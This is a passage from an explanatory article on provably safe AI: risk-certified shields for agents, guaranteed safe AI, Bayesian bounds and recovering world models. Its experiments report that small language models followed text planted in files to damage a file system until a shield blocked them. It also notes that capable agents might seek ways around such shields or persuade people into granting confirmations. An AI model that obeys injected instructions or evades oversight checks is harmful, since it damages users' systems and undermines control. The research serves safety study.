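Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. The agent starts in one corner and has 16 moves to reach the opposite one. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and the nine cells in the middle are unsafe. Without a shield, the worst agent enters these cells almost every time. The risk budget was 10%, with 95% confidence in the data.

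The researchers drew 100 datasets of 12,000 episodes each and built a new shield from each one. The certificates averaged 0.074, while the true worst-case risk averaged 0.008. In all 100 cases, the true risk was within both the certificate and the budget. By itself, this result shows with 95% confidence that the method fails on at most 3% of datasets drawn in this way, consistent with the permitted 5%.

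The gap between 0.074 and 0.008 reflects the method's caution, which also restricts the agent. One shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the available combinations of state and move. If the program could have used the observations it discarded, it would have needed to forbid only 25.5%. More data also lowered the certificate, which for the same shield fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

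The other test environment was a simulated file system, in which the agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. One way to cause harm was to change the access permissions before confirmation and then write or delete. The logs contained 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never caused harm. The table compares five shields built from these logs, averaged over 200 repetitions.

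| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Share of state-call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated model | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certified only for the agent that produced the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

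The shield that makes no allowance for error in the estimated model assigns every unobserved hazard a probability of zero, so it certifies zero risk and forbids nothing. The adversarial agent then causes harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield prevents this harm by forbidding about four of the 96 pairs. The competent agent succeeds in 99% of episodes with any of the five shields.

This shield probably depends more on the lists of outcomes than on the observed frequencies. With 4,000 observations, the confidence radius allows a worst case in which roughly 3 percentage points of probability move to a harmful outcome. If the agent could easily reach a state where a permitted call had such an outcome on its list, the certificate would be clearly above zero. A result of 0.00 therefore suggests that the shield blocks almost every path to a listed harmful outcome, much like a planner that ignores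 probabilities and requires that failure be impossible.

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind this shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small open language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two settings of randomness. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained planted text meant to make the agent cause harm. When the shield blocked a call, the language model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the task. The next table gives results for the scripted agent and for the language models at the less random setting.

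| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the shield, none of the seven controllers caused harm in 1,050 total episodes, which puts each controller's rate of harm at no more than 2% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, the largest model never caused harm when there was no planted text, but it followed planted text to a harmful result in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. The shield stopped all of these attacks and didn't reduce the model's success rate. The middle model tended to change permissions too early. It succeeded more often with the shield because, after a refusal, it went back to get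 the confirmation it had skipped.

These models were unlikely to look for ways around the shield. The proof covers any agent, however capable, but only if the proof's assumptions hold. A more capable agent is more likely to find a case where they don't.

### Where the certificate can fail

Leaving a possible outcome off a list breaks the guarantee. Suppose saving a file in a certain folder sometimes triggers another program that publishes it. If the engineer doesn't know this, the shield may permit the call, and the problem may never appear in the logs, however much data they contain.

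Listing too many outcomes is safe but requires many more observations. Suppose the engineer allowed every call in the file system to lead to any of 16 states, including a harmful one. To certify a ten-call task within a 5% budget, she would need over 350,000 observations of each permitted call in each state it can reach, even if no observed call had caused harm.

The certificate also covers only the harm that the engineer has defined. Sending a confidential file to the wrong customer counts as harm in the model only if one of the model's facts records such mistakes. The agent might also save a program that causes damage after the task has ended. The budget for defined harm applies to only one task. At the grid's average worst-case risk of 0.8%, an agent would have up to a 55% chance of causing harm at least once over 100 independent tasks.

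Stopping can be harmful too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, in which case HALT is no longer a safe fallback.

Replacing the language model can break the assumption that outcomes don't depend on the agent. In the file system, each attempt to get confirmation succeeds with probability 0.5. If a person gave the confirmation, a persuasive model might get it far more often than the scripted agent did. The old logs would then be misleading, even though the tools had not changed.

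The logs can provide evidence against the Markov assumption. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state, given the current state and call. They found no dependence in the 15 cases with enough data. When they removed from the state the fact that records confirmation, they found a dependence in 4 of 7 cases. This makes sense because, without that fact, the effects of a call depend on something earlier in the transcript.

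A clean test doesn't prove the assumption, because it can't detect a dependence on something further back or on states that the logs don't contain. Baheri and Wei therefore let the engineer declare a tolerance $\eta$, the largest L1 distance between the outcome distributions of two transcripts with the same facts. This adds at most $T\eta/2$ to the certified risk, where $T$ is the number of calls. For a ten-call task with a 5% risk budget, a tolerance of 0.01 could use up the whole budget. The test is much too coarse to confirm such a small value. In the file system, the largest distance it measured was 0.08, and chance alone could produce distances up to about 0.20. If the shield has closed every listed route to harm, the tolerance adds no risk, because it changes only the probabilities of listed outcomes.

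### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar approach, "guaranteed safe AI", for far more general systems. In the file system, the facts, the outcome lists and the model set make up what they call the world model. The definition of harm and the risk budget are the safety specification, and the worst-case calculation is the verifier. An AI that designs medicines or runs a power grid would need a much larger world model, and nobody could list its outcomes by hand.

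David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, outlined one such system earlier in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI services would draft formal models of parts of the world, and people would review them much as programmers review code. The combined model would be a set of models, so a proof would cover all of them. The planner would use this set to search for a policy, and people would examine the verified policy before deciding whether to deploy it. Dalrymple has since replaced this draft with Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA.

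The most common objection is that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. A larger set of models is more likely to contain the truth, but it may make the verifier too cautious to approve anything. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a critic gave the example of an AI that writes software. To approve safe code and reject code with a hidden vulnerability, the verifier needs a world model that distinguishes between them. Without one, a cautious verifier has to reject all code. The critic concluded that the world model would need to be nearly as capable as the AI, and that people probably couldn't build one, even with a lot of help from AI.

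A defender of the proposal replied that the model only has to predict what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain strength without modelling the whole climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without predicting its users. Similarly, a proof that an AI will never copy itself to an outside computer might not need a very detailed model. For a medical AI, a good model of the human body might be enough to show whether a chemical is harmful, even if the model leaves out many things the AI knows.

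The critic answered that a safety property can depend on almost anything in between, and asked for cases that existing verification tools can't handle. Baheri and Wei's experiments support the defender when the harm is narrow, since four facts were enough to stop several language models from damaging a file system. But those facts wouldn't show whether the code an agent writes into a permitted file contains a vulnerability, so the critic's example remains unanswered.

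A second objection is that verification programs that examine every state can't handle a detailed model of the world, and merging states loses precision. Dalrymple accepts that existing model checkers probably won't scale, but replies that a program can still compute a sound probability bound in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose to approve the policy, the policy isn't used.

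He also proposes using powerful AI systems to search for proofs. A poor suggestion from such a system can slow down the verifier but cannot make it accept a false proof. The earlier certificates for Markov decision processes have the same protection. However, the critic in the online discussion doubted that anyone could prove much about a detailed simulation that is too slow to run on many inputs.

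Dalrymple expects that if one of the plan's main hypotheses is false, people will notice before deployment, making the result "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the proof search, since a failed search produces no certificate, but less so for the world model. If every model in the set omits the same danger, the verifier can approve a dangerous policy without any warning.

### Weighing many models by their evidence

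Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, favours a Bayesian approach. The planner keeps many candidate models and gives each a probability, which rises or falls with how well the model predicts new data. In the online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender said this could help when an AI faces an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary neural network may rely on a single pattern that happened to fit its training data, such as telling types of tank apart by whether it was day or night, while a Bayesian planner would also keep the other explanations that fit.

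Such probabilities can provide a bound on harm if the true model is among the candidates. Let $w_n$ be the true model's probability after $n$ observations. Let $P^\star(x)$ be the probability it gives to the next observation $x$, and $\bar P(x)$ the average prediction of all the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities. Bayes' rule sets $w_{n+1} = w_n P^\star(x)/\bar P(x)$, so in the true environment

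$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w_n}{w_{n+1}}\right] = \sum_{x:\,P^\star(x) > 0} P^\star(x)\, \frac{\bar P(x)}{P^\star(x)} \;\le\; 1.$$

The ratio $w_0/w_n$ therefore starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average. The probability that such a positive quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model always keeps more than $\delta$ times its initial probability. The planner can discard every model whose probability falls to $\delta$ times its initial value or lower, and use the highest risk among the remaining models as its bound.

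Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a fall on the ledge is 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01 per step, and initially gives each value a probability of one third. The table shows the result after 500 steps without a fall.

| Chance of a fall per step | Probability of the model after 500 safe steps | Risk of a 20-step walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 72.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.003 | 26.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.2% |

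With $\delta = 0.05$, she discards a model once its probability falls to 1.7%, so she discards only the last one. The highest risk among the remaining models is 5.8%, which is over a 5% budget, so she rejects the walk. If she had used the probability-weighted average of the risks instead, she would have got 3.1% and approved it. That average would understate the risk by almost half if the true chance of a fall is 0.003 per step. She would need a total of about 2,035 safe steps to discard the middle model as well.

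The critic in the discussion doubted that a planner would ever act if it had to be cautious about a million models. The defender replied that models can differ in most of their predictions and still agree on the ones that matter. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door. Similarly, the bound stays low if every remaining model predicts a low risk for the plan, however much the models differ elsewhere.

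Obtaining the candidate models is a harder problem. The critic argued that if the candidates are ordinary neural networks, many will share the same false pattern, and the Bayesian method will do little better than training several networks and comparing them. The planner must also determine whether a given model predicts harm, which is difficult if nobody can interpret the model. The defender agreed that the practical benefits are speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse. The bound above assumes that one of the candidates is true, so it doesn't settle how to obtain them.

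### Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

Recent publications still treat verified world models as a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them among its priorities but calls them challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn such models themselves. As an agent gathers experience, it would improve a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper supports this proposal with separate earlier results, such as methods that measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses.

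An agent that plans well may already have an implicit model of its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which transition probabilities an engineer can work out from an agent's choices. Earlier work showed that an agent must have an accurate model if it performs almost optimally on every goal. Lu and colleagues prove that this condition is unrealistic, because any agent of a certain simple type that isn't optimal does far worse than the best policy on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time.

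Suppose a move succeeds with probability $p$. The engineer gives the agent a choice between two goals: exactly $r$ successes in $n$ tries, or exactly $r+1$. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent picks the more likely one, and comparing the two probabilities shows that it prefers $r$ successes when

$$p \;\le\; \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

For example, let $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$. The agent picks 18 successes over 17, and 18 over 19. The engineer concludes that $p$ lies between $18/21 = 0.857$ and $19/21 = 0.905$, and uses the midpoint, 0.881, as her estimate.

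An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. If its chance of reaching each test goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, with $\delta$ below one half, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\,p(1-p)\right).$$

In the experiments with 100 tries, this limit was about 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier result.

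To identify the transitions the agent handles this well, the method needs a reference value for $p$ from a simulator, logs or direct measurement. It certifies a transition only if the agent's choices agree with this value. An engineer can therefore use the method to check an agent against probabilities she already has, but not to learn how an unknown environment behaves. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, the same behaviour can be nearly optimal under an incorrect world model, so its behaviour alone doesn't reveal the true probabilities.

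They tested the method on simulated agents that had learned a grid world with 20 states from 4,000 random steps. The error on certified transitions fell as the number of tries increased, while the error on the others stayed high. In a larger maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently collected the key and opened the door. When the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents planned explicitly with a model the researchers had built from the samples, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on a language model.

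The estimates are also too coarse for many safety checks. An error of 0.67 percentage points per step would require a risk allowance of 12.6 points over a 20-step walk, far more than a 5% budget. Rare events are even harder to check because, with 100 tries, a perfect agent makes the same choices for any probability below about 0.0099. The engineer therefore can't distinguish a 0.001 chance of slipping from a 0.006 chance. The method can certify an ordinary step such as picking up a key, but the theory assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Its guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an environment where the agent can do irreversible harm, such as permanently deleting a database.
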